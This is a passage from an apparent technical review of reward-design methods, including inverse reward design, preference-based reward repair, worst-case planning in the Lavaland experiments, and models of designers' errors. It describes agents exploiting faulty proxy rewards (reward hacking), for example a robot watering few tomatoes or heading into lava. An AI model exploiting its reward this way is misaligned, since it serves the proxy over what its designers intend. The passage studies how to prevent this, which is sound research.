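The designer of the lava robot could have ranked any number of trajectories on dirt and grass without learning anything about lava. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), software chooses the test environments. It looks for environments where the current proxy probably leads to much worse behaviour than the designer wants, and asks the designer for a reward function that suits each one. Robotics experts confirmed that the environments it found were edge cases where the robot behaved badly.

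He and Dragan acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the software will find such cases, and that it needs to draw from a realistic distribution of environments, which is hard to obtain. For example, it could propose a site with lava only if somebody had put lava in the simulator.

### Repairing a reward that has gone wrong

When an agent exploits its reward, the designer can fix the reward by hand or discard it and learn a new one from people's preferences. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the proxy and learn a correction to add to it:

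repaired reward = proxy reward + correction.

Their method also needs a reference policy, which is some other way of doing the task and need not be a good one. Each round has four steps:

1. Train an agent on the current version of the reward.
2. Record several runs by this agent and the same number by the reference policy.
3. Ask which run is better in every pair that combines one of each.
4. Fit the correction to all the answers so far.

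Many corrections would fit the answers, so the method favours small ones. It tries to leave both runs' scores unchanged if the proxy already ranks the pair correctly. If the ranking is wrong, it tries to lower the worse run's score rather than raise the better run's, on the reasoning that most reward hacking comes from proxies that overrate something.

A small example with invented numbers shows why this can be quick. The proxy gives option A 10 points, B 8 and C 3, while the designer likes B best and A least. The agent chooses A and the reference policy chooses C. The designer prefers C, so the method lowers A's score below 3. B now has the highest score, and the agent switches to it after a single question. But if there were also an option D, which the designer liked even more than B but the proxy gave only 2 points, the agent would still switch to B. The designer would say that B is better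 than C, and the proxy already ranks them that way, so the method would make no further change and the agent would never try D. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the agent's behaviour stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy, but the proof assumes faultless answers and doesn't guarantee the best behaviour.

They tested the method on four simulated tasks with known faults.

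| Task | Fault in the proxy | Questions per round | Questions in two rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | A sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered | 361 | 722 |
| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | 361 | 722 |
| Insulin treatment | Puts financial cost before health | 1,521 | 3,042 |
| Pandemic policy | Leaves out political cost | 6,241 | 12,482 |

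After two rounds, the repaired reward led to much better results than any other method on every task except traffic, where it tied with learning a reward from scratch. With further rounds, it matched or beat every other method on all four tasks.

At a minute per question, two rounds of the pandemic task would take someone 208 hours. That overstates the work somewhat, because the 6,241 pairs in a round come from only 158 runs, which a person could rank with about a thousand comparisons. The researchers considered real experts too expensive, so they simulated the answers from the intended reward, with only random errors. The repair worked less well on the tomato task when they made the answers noisier, so that a pair that would have been judged correctly 90% of the time was judged correctly only 75% of the time.

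Other results support treating a faulty reward as evidence of what its designer wants. When the researchers replaced the proxy in the tomato task with a random function, the method no longer found near-optimal behaviour. So the sprinkler proxy contained useful information about the goal, even though it had led the agent to water few of the tomatoes. After 1,800 answers, the rival method, which used preferences alone, had learned that being at a tomato is good, and its agent stayed at one tomato instead of visiting them all.

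A repaired reward function can also fail when agents train on it for longer. When the researchers trained agents on the repaired insulin reward for much longer than they had during the repair, performance eventually got worse.

### Which defects each method can find

None of these papers sorts its results by the defect classes from requirements engineering, so the following comparison is inferred from how the methods work.

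| Method | Defects it can expose | Defects it will probably miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection by readers | Wrong signs, conflicting statements, omissions that are on a list | Bad behaviour that emerges only when rewards add up over a run |
| Goal tree | Goals that nobody measures, terms that serve no goal | Missing goals, wrong weights |
| Questions about invented trajectories | Wrong weights | Missing features, measurements that don't fit their objective |
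| Comparing rankings | Any fault that changes the order of the trajectories ranked | Faults in behaviour that nobody included |
| Searching for environments | False domain assumptions | Assumptions built into the simulator |
| Repair from preferences | Faults that the trained agent exploits | Good options that the proxy underrates |

Ambiguity is a partial exception to the table, because any method that shows people concrete behaviour can help with it. Someone who asked for "less congestion" will probably see that cars blocking a slip road are not what they meant. But if several people answer and meant different things, a method that pools their answers will produce a compromise without showing that they disagreed.

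Inconsistency is harder to classify. To answer a question about a trade-off, the designer has to decide which of two conflicting aims matters more, but the question doesn't show them that the original reward already ranked one above the other.

The hardest defect to find is a feature nobody thought to measure. Suppose a designer watches two runs at the lava site, one that takes 7 steps through the lava and one that takes 9 steps around it, and prefers the longer one. The runs differ in only one feature she listed, the number of steps, and she doesn't want the robot to waste steps, so her preference suggests that the list is missing a feature.

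The repair method can use this answer if the robot's observations distinguish lava from dirt, even if the designer gave lava no weight. The omitted political cost was a case like this, because it depended on infections and restrictions that the agent could already observe. If lava and dirt look the same to the robot, the method has to tie the correction to something else, such as the location of those two cells, and the correction won't help at the next site. The simulated tests also cannot measure how often a person would notice the problem, because their answers came from the intended reward, which by definition leaves nothing out.

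A method that invents trajectories does worse here, because it describes them only by the features on its list. The designer would have to choose between a route of 7 steps and one of 9. She would sensibly choose 7, and the robot would still drive into the lava. She might have thought of lava if asked what else she would want to know about the two routes, but the preference methods described here only let her say that one is better or, in some cases, that they are equally good.

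## Inferring the intended reward from the written one

The methods for checking and repairing a reward all require more work from the designer, who has to rank runs, answer questions or revise the function. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses the existing reward function as evidence of the intended one. The agent receives this proxy reward and a model of the setting the designer wrote it for, and works out how probable each possible intended reward is.

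### From the intention to the text and back

The method's one assumption about designers is that they are likely to write a proxy to the extent that it leads to truly good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. This likelihood doesn't depend on how the proxy would work anywhere else. Someone who adjusts a reward until the robot behaves well in a test yard roughly fits this description.

Suppose the designer's intention is w, a set of weights on features. The probability that she writes a particular proxy is then

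P(proxy | w) = exp(β × V(proxy, w)) / Z(w),

where V is the expected intended reward of the behaviour that the proxy produces in her setting. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β × V) over every proxy she could have written, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β expresses how good she is at choosing. If β is 0, she picks a proxy at random and the agent can learn nothing from it. The larger β is, the more surely she picks one of the best.

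Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(proxy | w) × P(w),

where P(w) is how probable the agent thought the intention was before it saw the proxy.

In a small example, a robot in a yard can take a dirt route or a grass route. The designer writes either "penalise grass", which sends the robot along the dirt, or "ignore grass", which sends it over the grass. The route that fits her intention is worth 1 and the other 0. With β at 2, the probabilities are as follows.

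| What the designer wants | Writes "penalise grass" | Writes "ignore grass" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The robot keeps off the grass | e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88 | 0.12 |
| The robot takes the grass route | 0.12 | 0.88 |

If the robot reads "penalise grass", its probability that grass matters rises from 0.5 to 0.88. It would rise to only 0.73 with β at 1, and to 0.98 with β at 4.

Suppose the robot also starts with a 0.5 probability that lava is harmful. The yard contains no lava, so whether lava is harmful doesn't change the value of either route or the designer's chance of writing either proxy. The probability therefore stays at 0.5. The robot can learn from the proxy only about things that make a difference in the setting it was written for.

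The same omission would support a different conclusion if the yard had contained a short cut across lava. If the designer had then written a reward that ignored lava and sent the robot over it, the same arithmetic would lower the probability that lava is harmful from 0.5 to 0.12. An agent therefore needs an accurate record of the setting as well as the reward. If it wrongly believed that the designer had tested the reward near lava, it would become fairly confident that lava is safe.

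Other formal models leave this information out. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the proxy is independent of the environment given the true reward. On that assumption, knowing the environment does not help to interpret the proxy.

Under inverse reward design, a robot can ignore an explicit warning about something absent from the designer's setting. Suppose she writes a penalty of 100 for lava although the yard has none. The penalty doesn't change how the robot behaves in the yard, so V is the same with or without it, and the robot's belief about lava stays at 0.5. The model of her setting should probably include lava, since she evidently had it in mind, but somebody has to add it.

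### The comparison with language

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their method as a pragmatic interpretation of rewards, after the branch of linguistics that studies what people mean beyond the literal content of their words. In recent models of this, a literal listener takes words at their agreed meaning, and a speaker picks words that will give such a listener the right idea. A pragmatic listener knows this and reasons back from the words to what the speaker probably meant. In reward design, the designer is the speaker, an agent that simply maximises the proxy is the literal listener, and an agent that uses inverse reward design is the pragmatic listener.

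The comparison helps explain the purpose of Z(w), which adds up everything else the designer could have written. A listener concludes that only some of the apples are red because the speaker could have said "all". Similarly, a designer's silence about lava is informative only in the yard with the lava short cut, because only there would a designer who minded about lava have had a reason to mention it.

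### Why the calculation is hard

With two possible proxies, Z(w) takes seconds to work out by hand. But a designer who chooses among ten values for each of four weights has 10,000 possible proxies. To evaluate each one, the agent has to work out how a robot would behave if it maximised that proxy, which is itself a planning problem. If the weights can take any value, there are infinitely many such problems.

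The agent can't leave Z(w) out, because it differs between intentions. For example, one intention might be to keep off the grass, and another might be identical except that every route is worth 10 points more. The designer would write each proxy with the same probability under both intentions. Without Z(w), however, the second would look e²⁰ (nearly 500 million) times as likely as the first when β is 2.

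Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. In the first, Sample-Z, the agent draws a limited number of proxies at random, plans with each, and adds up only those. It can reuse the plans for every intention it considers. They found that it helped to include the intention itself in the sum, as one more proxy the designer could have written. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell's 2021 doctoral thesis, gives a likely reason: the largest term accounts for most of a sum of exponentials, and no proxy serves an intention better than the intention itself. The thesis also corrects the formula for this sum, which lacks an exponential in the 2017 paper.

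The second approximation, MaxEnt-Z, borrows from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. The agent works out how the proxy would lead it to behave in the designer's setting. It then infers the reward as if the designer had demonstrated this behaviour β times. This method replaces Z(w) with a sum over the routes a robot could take, which is easier to compute than a sum over proxies.

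In the yard example, this also gives 0.88, but the two calculations don't always agree. If the alternative to minding about grass is being indifferent between the routes, the exact answer is 0.64 and MaxEnt-Z gives 0.68.

Although the proxy ends up as a set of imaginary demonstrations, the designer often can't give real ones instead. As the thesis points out, nobody can steer a robot arm with seven joints by controlling its motors directly. But a person can write down what the arm should achieve and let a planner find the movements.

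### Planning for the worst case

Once the agent has a range of possible intended rewards, it still has to decide what to do. If it takes the obvious approach and maximises the average reward over all the possibilities, its uncertainty has no effect on its behaviour, because this is the same as planning with a single reward function, the average one.

At the lava site, the robot can take 7 steps across two cells of lava or 9 steps around them. Suppose the robot knows nothing about this unfamiliar ground and considers three weights for it equally likely.

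| Weight of the unfamiliar ground | Straight | Way round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −100 | −197 | 1 |
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| +100 | 203 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 1 |
| Worst case | −197 | 1 |

A robot that maximises the average goes straight through the lava, exactly as it would have done with the literal proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the agent draw a set of possible rewards and choose the route that does best under the worst reward in the set:

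choose the route ξ that maximises the minimum over i of wᵢ·φ(ξ),

where each wᵢ is one of the sampled sets of weights and φ(ξ) is the amount of each feature along the route.

How cautious this makes the agent depends partly on the number of samples in the set. If the agent assigns a 10% probability to lava being harmful, a set of 10 samples has a 65% chance of containing at least one reward that penalises lava. A set of 50 almost certainly contains one.

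The worst case also depends on where each reward function has its zero. Adding 10 points to every route under one reward function doesn't change what the designer wants, but it can change which reward function is the worst case. Suppose an arbitrary choice in how the features are coded gives one of two options a score of 0 under every sampled reward. The agent will then choose that option unless the other one beats it under all of them.

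Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three ways of setting a common zero. The first measures every reward relative to the agent's starting position, which tends to make the agent stay put when it is very unsure. The second measures rewards relative to the average behaviour that the proxy would produce in the designer's setting, so the agent falls back on what it would have done there. The third adjusts for the total reward available. The second worked best in their tests, perhaps because the test maps were similar to the training map.

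It mattered more whether the agent took the worst reward separately at each step or once for the whole route. It did much better when it took the worst reward at each step. The researchers suspect this is because the agent has only a limited set of samples. Judging the whole route at once requires a single sample that is pessimistic about every type of ground, while judging each step separately lets the agent use a different pessimistic sample for each type.

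### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid where a robot should reach a target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The researchers compared an agent that took the proxy literally with one that combined inverse reward design and worst-case planning, counting the runs in which each entered at least one lava cell.

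In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava but had no evidence from the designer's setting about how to value it. Another version modelled reward hacking by giving the robot two sensors that always agreed about the terrain on the training map. On the test map, one sensor mistook lava for the target and the other mistook it for grass. If the proxy relied on the first sensor, a literal agent would head for the lava. An agent using inverse reward design could work out that the designer might just as well have relied on the second sensor, since that would have produced the same behaviour in training. It planned for the worst case and went to a target that both sensors recognised. In both versions, the agent using inverse reward design entered lava less often than the literal agent.

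The other two versions were harder because the robot had no indicator for lava. It received 50 measurements for each cell, which varied around averages that depended on the terrain. The designer intended a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgot that lava might exist. In one version, she fitted a linear formula to predict these rewards from the measurements, using 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. In the other, she trained a classifier to label every cell as target, dirt or grass, and attached the rewards to the labels.

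With the linear formula, the method worked about as well as in the simpler versions. Many formulas agree about dirt, grass and targets but disagree about lava, and some of them give lava a low score. The agent had no reason to think these less likely than the formula it had received, and because it planned for the worst case, it acted as if lava had a low score.

With the classifier, both the literal agent and the cautious one did worse. One reason is that a single mistake can be enough to lure the robot. If the classifier takes a lava cell for a target 5% of the time and there are 20 lava cells, the chance of at least one false target is 64% (the numbers are invented, but the researchers describe this effect). The other reason is that the inference was harder, because the agent was looking for a linear reward and the labels are not a linear function of the measurements. The agent had to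 find a linear reward that roughly reproduced the designer's intended behaviour and also work out how uncertain to be about it. The first task was much easier when the proxy was itself linear.

This result deserves some weight, because the classifier version is the closest to the lava story with which the paper begins.

The experiment also favored caution. Lava was the only unfamiliar thing on the test maps, so avoiding everything unfamiliar was always right. The researchers counted only contact with lava, so a robot that never moved would have had a perfect record. They also chose their planning method by comparing the options on the two simpler versions, which may slightly inflate the results there. The researchers either drew the proxies at random or set them by hand, so nobody wrote them with a real task in mind. One reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked to see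 the method used on a real-world problem with a reward obtained from a human.

### Limits of the method

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of worst-case planning. A robot that avoids lava because it might be bad will also avoid a giant pot of gold, because that might be bad too. The table above shows why, since the possible gain of 203 points on the straight route has no influence on the choice. They expect that the agent will need to ask the designer further questions.

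The method also needs the intended reward, or something close to it, to be among the rewards the agent considers. Their example is a version of Lavaland in which the robot sees terrain only as a mixture of red, green and blue. If lava is pure red, grass is pure green and the target is yellow (red plus green), a linear reward must give the target the sum of the scores for lava and grass. No choice of weights can then make lava and grass bad and the target good. The agent would divide all of its belief among wrong rewards, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the error.

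The result also depends on P(w), the agent's beliefs before it reads the proxy. Another reviewer asked what to do about these beliefs, which matter most for whatever the designer's setting did not test. The robot's belief about lava stayed at 0.5 only because it began there. If it had started at 0.01, it would have finished at 0.01. The method identifies where the proxy is uninformative, but it does not supply the agent's beliefs there.

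Finally, in the model of the designer, mistakes are random and independent, and one number sets how common they are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave systematic errors for later work. Many people who wrote rewards for Hungry Thirsty made such an error when they ranked the four states and forgot that rewards add up.

### A separate reward for each environment

A designer who wants one reward function to work in many environments often corrects the behaviour in one and spoils it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let her write a different reward for each environment. The rewards don't have to agree. The penalty for grass could be 1 in one yard and 5 in the next, as long as each produces the right behaviour where it applies. The agent treats all of them as evidence of the same intention and multiplies their probabilities:

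P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) × P(proxy₁ | w) × P(proxy₂ | w) × …

If the designer writes "penalise grass" for two yards like the one above, the probability that grass matters rises to 0.98. If she writes "penalise grass" for one and "ignore grass" for the other, the two objectives cancel out and the probability returns to 0.5.

Ratner and colleagues tested this with rewards that people had written, which partly meets the reviewer's request. In one study, 30 people set the weights for a robot on five grid maps. In another, 60 people set them for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. The participants were ordinary internet users who adjusted the weights with sliders. Each wrote a separate reward for each environment and also a single reward for all of them together. Over the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less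 regret in new environments. Regret is the intended reward that the robot loses compared with the best possible behaviour.

Part of this gain could have come from the inference rather than the separate rewards. To check, Ratner and colleagues also applied inverse reward design to the single reward. In the grid study, this reduced its regret, so reading the proxy as evidence helped even when real people had written it. Separate rewards still did significantly better. In both cases the agent planned with the average of the possible rewards, so the studies are evidence for the inference but not for worst-case planning.

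The participants had an easier job than real designers. They saw the path the robot was supposed to take and only had to find weights that reproduced it. The sliders also listed every feature that mattered, so nobody could forget one.

In follow-up studies on the grid maps, with 20 people for each set of maps, the method had a clear advantage when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. With all five on every map, participants had to weigh all the terrain types against one another each time, as they did with a single reward. With only two, the task was easy either way. Separate rewards saved time when there were five maps, but not significantly when there were three, seven or nine.

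The follow-ups also found that some maps are more informative than others. Where only a few reward functions produced the right path, participants took longer to find one, but the robot then did better on new maps. The yard without lava is the opposite extreme, because any weight for lava gives the right path there.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the designer's mistakes in different environments are independent. If she has the same misconception in each one, the agent will count every repetition as new evidence. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, study a related problem, in which an agent has learned two conflicting reward functions because its assumptions about one or both sources are wrong. Their method falls back on a broader range of possible rewards, which is safer but less informative. In a toy environment,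 they found that it balanced safety and informativeness well.

### Getting more evidence from the designer

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, argue that a single proxy contains too little information, because it shows only which behaviour the designer considers best in her setting. In their example, Alice is setting up a program to buy flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She first tells the program to minimise the price, and it picks a $6 flight with a stop. When she adds a penalty for stops, it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she considers the job done. She has forgotten about overnight flights because the program never wrongly chose one. Inverse reward design would make the program unsure about overnight flights, but the program still could not work out what Alice prefers.

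Mindermann and colleagues have the program offer Alice a short list of reward functions and ask which is best. It might offer two that ignore stops, one leading to an $8 daytime flight and the other to a $6 overnight flight. Alice would prefer the $7 flight to either, but her choice of the $8 flight reveals that she dislikes flying overnight. Asking her to pick the best of five proxies has five possible answers, while comparing them in pairs can reveal any of 120 complete rankings. Short lists also make Z(w) easy to compute, because the program only has to sum over the options on the list.

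In tests with simulated designers, as few as five questions, even with randomly chosen short lists, led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Choosing the most informative questions improved the results further. The program could also infer non-linear rewards from questions about linear ones, which loosens one of the original method's limits.

Such questions would not help with lava, however. If the yard has no lava, no reward function can make the robot cross it, so the designer's choices among reward functions cannot reveal what she thinks of it. Learning that requires a different environment, and *Assisted Robust Reward Design* proposes new ones to the designer. It uses the same model of the designer as inverse reward design, and picks the environment in which her next reward function would rule out the most possible intended rewards.

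In its simplified driving task, a car had to merge into another lane. The environments that looked hardest, with the most traffic and obstacles close by, were often not the most informative. One of the most informative was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward made the car crash. In a study, 14 robotics experts wrote rewards for the proposed environments and for random or difficult-looking ones. The rewards written for the proposed environments led to fewer violations of seven basic checks, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The method needs a lot of computation because the software has to plan with every sampled reward in every environment it considers. With 1,000 rewards and 100 environments, it would have to solve 100,000 planning problems for each proposal.

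*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) moves the questions to deployment. The robot meets new environments in batches and asks the designer about each one, including about features it has never encountered. It uses a risk-averse planner to stay safe while learning.

### Cheaper caution, and caution without a model of the designer

An agent that plans for the worst case has to consider many reward functions while operating. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by settling on one reward function in advance. The method infers the weights from demonstrations rather than from a proxy, and measures how uncertain each weight is. For each terrain, the robot uses the average of the possible weights if the uncertainty is below a threshold, and the lowest if it is above. In a simulated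 village, a ground robot using this method completely avoided the dangerous terrain in two of three test scenarios, and took less risk than related methods in all three. A developer can inspect the weights before the robot sets out, but still has to choose the threshold, which serves the same purpose as the number of samples in worst-case planning.

A recent method related to worst-case planning needs no model of how the designer chose the proxy. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) start from a reference policy, an existing way of doing the task. They assume only that the proxy and the intended reward have a correlation of r across the situations this policy visits. The agent then looks for the behaviour that does best under the worst reward consistent with that assumption. Liu and colleagues show that this amounts to maximising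 the proxy minus a penalty that grows as the agent departs from the reference policy. The penalty's weight relative to the proxy is √(1 − r²)/r, which is about 0.5 when r is 0.9 and about 3.2 when r is 0.3.

The correlation doesn't limit how bad the intended reward could be in situations that the reference policy never visits, so a cautious agent should avoid them. This is the lava problem again, with the reference policy's experience in place of the designer's yard.

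In five simulated environments, the method had better worst-case results than an earlier one that also keeps the agent close to a reference policy. That is not very surprising, since the method optimises the worst case. Its results were also higher on average and more consistent over a wide range of correlations, which is more informative. But somebody has to choose r, and it is hard to know how closely a proxy correlates with a reward that nobody has written down.

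## Modelling the mistakes designers really make

Nobody can observe a designer's intended reward directly, so any method of inferring it from the written one needs an error model, which is an assumption about how likely a designer with a given intention is to write each possible objective. Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the setting they have in mind. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an overview of mathematical work in this area, warns that we shouldn't expect to get the error model exactly right. If designers' mistakes don't follow the assumed pattern, an agent can calculate correctly and still infer the wrong intention.

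### Two readings of one reward

In the Hungry Thirsty experiment, where the aim was for an agent to spend as few steps hungry as possible, participant P25 submitted this reward:

| State of the agent | P25's reward |
| --- | --- |
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1.0 |

Booth and colleagues report that the best policy under this reward is to drink water indefinitely. A rough calculation agrees for layouts where the food is far from the water. An agent that stays at the water earns about 0.2 per step. If the food is nine steps away, an agent that walks there, eats until it is thirsty and walks back loses about 0.1 per step. (If the food is only three steps away, the round trip earns about 0.3 and wins.)

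Suppose an agent reads P25's reward, believes that P25 tested the reward on a long layout, and thinks it equally likely that P25 wants the agent to be fed or just wants it to drink. Its conclusion depends on how it thinks P25 chose the numbers. The comparison below is not in Booth and colleagues' paper, and its probabilities are invented.

If the agent assumes, as in inverse reward design, that P25 chose the numbers for the behaviour they produce, it will treat them as evidence that P25 wants drinking, because they produce drinking. With the same settings as in the grass example (β = 2), a designer who wants drinking writes such a reward with probability 0.88, and a designer who wants a fed agent writes one with probability 0.12.

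If the agent assumes instead that P25 was ranking the four states, it should compare states that differ only in hunger. P25 gave 1.0 to being neither hungry nor thirsty and 0.3 to being only hungry, and gave −0.35 to being only thirsty and −1.0 to being both, so the fed state scores higher in both pairs. A designer who cares about hunger might rank the fed state higher 90% of the time in each pair, and so 81% of the time in both. A designer who doesn't care about hunger would rank it higher in both pairs by chance 25% of the time.

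| How the agent thinks P25 chose the numbers | Likelihood if P25 wants it fed | Likelihood if P25 wants it to drink | Probability that P25 wants it to drink |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| For the behaviour they produce | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| By ranking the states | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

So the same four numbers make one agent fairly sure it should drink and the other fairly sure it should eat. We know the second agent is closer to the truth because P25 described ranking the states while choosing the numbers.

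The second agent still gets something wrong. P25 also said that not being thirsty is better than not being hungry, and scored the states accordingly. An agent that takes the ranking literally will infer that P25 cares about both, and more about thirst, when thirst matters only because a thirsty agent can't eat. It will probably still go to the food, since it can't reach the top-ranked state any other way. To recover the actual aim, it would also have to account for the fact that designers often reward a means as if it were an end.

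A second designer who made P25's mistake would only raise the first agent's confidence in drinking, to 0.98. In a 2024 talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the inverse reward design paper, recommended that AI systems stay uncertain about the reward. She said this protects them against coincidences in their training data but doesn't help if the feedback itself is systematically biased.

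Real designers probably do some of both. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 experts said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error, which means they had looked at behaviour. In the experiment, half of the participants pointed out a specific fault before they changed their reward. An agent that is unsure which description fits its designer should average the two answers, weighted by how plausible it finds each description. The average would fall between 0.24 and 0.88 and would reflect what the agent knows much better than either figure alone.

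### An error model for each kind of defect

Designers can make mistakes other than ranking states wrongly. The classes of defect from requirements engineering suggest some of these, and each calls for a different inference. The models below translate the classes into probabilities, and none of the papers on reward inference sets them out.

**Omissions.** A designer may never have thought of a feature, in which case its weight is zero whatever she would have wanted. Suppose the agent starts with a 0.5 probability that the feature is harmful and then finds a weight of zero. If designers overlook such features 10% of the time, the probability of harm drops to 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. If they overlook them half the time, it drops only to 0.33. If nobody could have thought of the feature, it stays at 0.5, because the zero gives no evidence about the intended weight.

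**Slips.** A designer who types a plus instead of a minus has written the opposite of what she wants. Suppose an agent finds a reward of +100 for collisions. If it assigns a 0.1% chance to a designer wanting collisions and a 1% chance to a designer getting a sign wrong, it should be 91% sure that the sign is a slip. It should assign a lower chance of a slip to terms that affected behaviour in the designer's tests, because she would probably have noticed a robot that was trying to crash.

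**Ambiguities** arise when the designer has one idea, such as less congestion, and several features could measure it. The agent should treat the feature she wrote as one candidate and keep considering the others that would have looked just as good to her. Her background is also evidence of what she meant. In the water-tank example, "water level" is more likely to mean the minimum level if a software engineer wrote it.

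**False domain assumptions** limit where a written objective applies. The agent can learn from the objective as usual where the assumption holds, but should return to what it believed before reading the objective where the assumption fails. The rule that each of an aircraft's landing legs must bear 6,300 kg is good evidence of what the designers wanted in an ordinary landing, but poor evidence of what they wanted in a landing on one leg. But the agent has to know what the designers assumed, which they may never have put into words.

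An agent can handle an inconsistency more easily if it can still see the conflicting terms separately. It can then treat them as two pieces of evidence about one intention, much as Ratner and colleagues' method treats rewards written for different environments.

Each of these models needs a number for how often designers make the mistake, and defect counts don't supply it directly. At Bosch, 26% of the recorded defects were omissions. That is a share of the defects somebody had already found, and it doesn't account for objectives with no defect, so it can't be used as the chance that a given objective omits something. The rate also depends on the unit counted. The same 154 omissions come to about 8 for every 100 requirements in the final document, while the probability that the document as a whole omitted something was 100%. A reward function with four weights is not much like either a single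 requirement or a document with 2,000 of them.

The Hungry Thirsty experiment does give a rate per objective, with 53% of rewards faulty, but only for a toy task in which nobody could forget a feature. The Bosch counts support the weaker conclusion that an error model shouldn't treat either omissions or incorrect statements as negligible.

### What the designer could have written

An error model also needs a list of the other objectives the designer could have written, which inverse reward design sums over in Z(w). Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens when the list is wrong. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because he doesn't notice the cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes he saw both will infer that he likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

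Freedman and colleagues note that a proxy reward is also chosen from an unstated list of options. In the yard with a shortcut across lava, the designer's reward didn't mention lava, and the robot inferred that lava was safe. If her software had no setting for lava, she would have written the same reward whatever she thought of it, so the robot should have inferred nothing about lava from it.

They tested the effect in simulated grids, using demonstrated routes instead of written rewards. In each test, a simulated person picked the best route from one set, and the robot interpreted the choice as if it came from another. Usually the error made no difference to what the robot did. The average loss was highest, at 2.06, when the best route was one that only the robot thought was available and the person also had options the robot didn't know about. One case in that class had a loss of 24.7. The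 average was 0.23 or less in every other class.

Losses that large occur when the person's choice is the worst option on the robot's list. Suppose somebody can choose only between two bad routes and takes the one with slightly less lava. If every other route on the robot's list is shorter and crosses less lava than the chosen one, the robot will infer that the person prefers longer routes and more lava.

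Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should assume a large set of options, because the person's choice is then less likely to be the worst option in the set. This seems sensible as protection against the worst case, but it wouldn't help the designer whose software had no setting for lava, because the robot's mistake there was to assume she had more options than she did. Most of the tests also used random sets of options, so the averages don't show how often real people's options would cause trouble.

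### Designers who are wrong about the agent

Some designers write a reward that would make sense for an agent that works differently from the one they have. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of a supervisor who wants an agent to reach a safe state. One switch leads to the safe state and another to an unsafe one, but the supervisor has mixed them up. The reward she expects to work therefore makes the agent press the wrong switch, and any reward that works in reality will look wrong to her.

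They prove that in such cases there may be no single "true" reward that is right both in the designer's picture of the world and in the real one. They conclude that this rules out methods like inverse reward design, which look for one, and that an agent should instead work out which states the designer expects it to reach or avoid. But their example depends on rewarding the agent for pressing a switch. If the supervisor could reward arrival in the safe state, the same reward would work however the switches were wired. So the proof is a good reason to reward outcomes where possible, but a less general objection to inverse reward design than they suggest.

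Their algorithm starts from a model of the designer's beliefs. It computes which states every optimal policy would visit if those beliefs were true, and treats these as possible goals. It treats states that no optimal policy would visit as possibly forbidden. It then searches for a policy in the real environment that reaches all of the possible goals and avoids all of the possibly forbidden states. If there isn't one, it queries the designer about particular states.

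On five kinds of grid map, the algorithm needed between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average and guaranteed that the agent would meet the designer's expectations. A modified version of inverse reward design violated about one to six expectations on average. The comparison is weak evidence about the original method, because the modified version didn't calculate probabilities and couldn't ask questions. The algorithm also received a complete and correct account of the designer's false beliefs, which nobody would normally have.

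It would also misinterpret P25, who had no false beliefs about food, water or walls. The algorithm assumes that designers foresee the best policy under their own reward. Since P25's reward makes drinking optimal, the algorithm would list the food as possibly forbidden. Drinking forever would then satisfy everything on its lists, so it would never ask a question. (This follows from how the algorithm works; Mechergui and Sreedharan don't discuss the case.) Their general framework does allow for designers who reason badly about what a reward will lead to, but somebody would have to specify how those designers reason. Mechergui and Sreedharan leave out mistakes in writing the reward down.

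### The case against detailed models

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give reasons to doubt that an agent should always use the most realistic model of its designer. They compare "literal" people, who simply do a task well, with "pedagogic" people, who do it in a way that teaches an observer.

For example, suppose a robot sees somebody take a paved path and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. A literal person who doesn't mind the grass uses either route equally often, whereas a pedagogic one always walks on the grass to show that it's allowed. If the robot starts with a 0.5 probability that the grass is forbidden and assumes the person is literal, that probability rises to 0.67. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, it becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, which is justified only if the person really is teaching.

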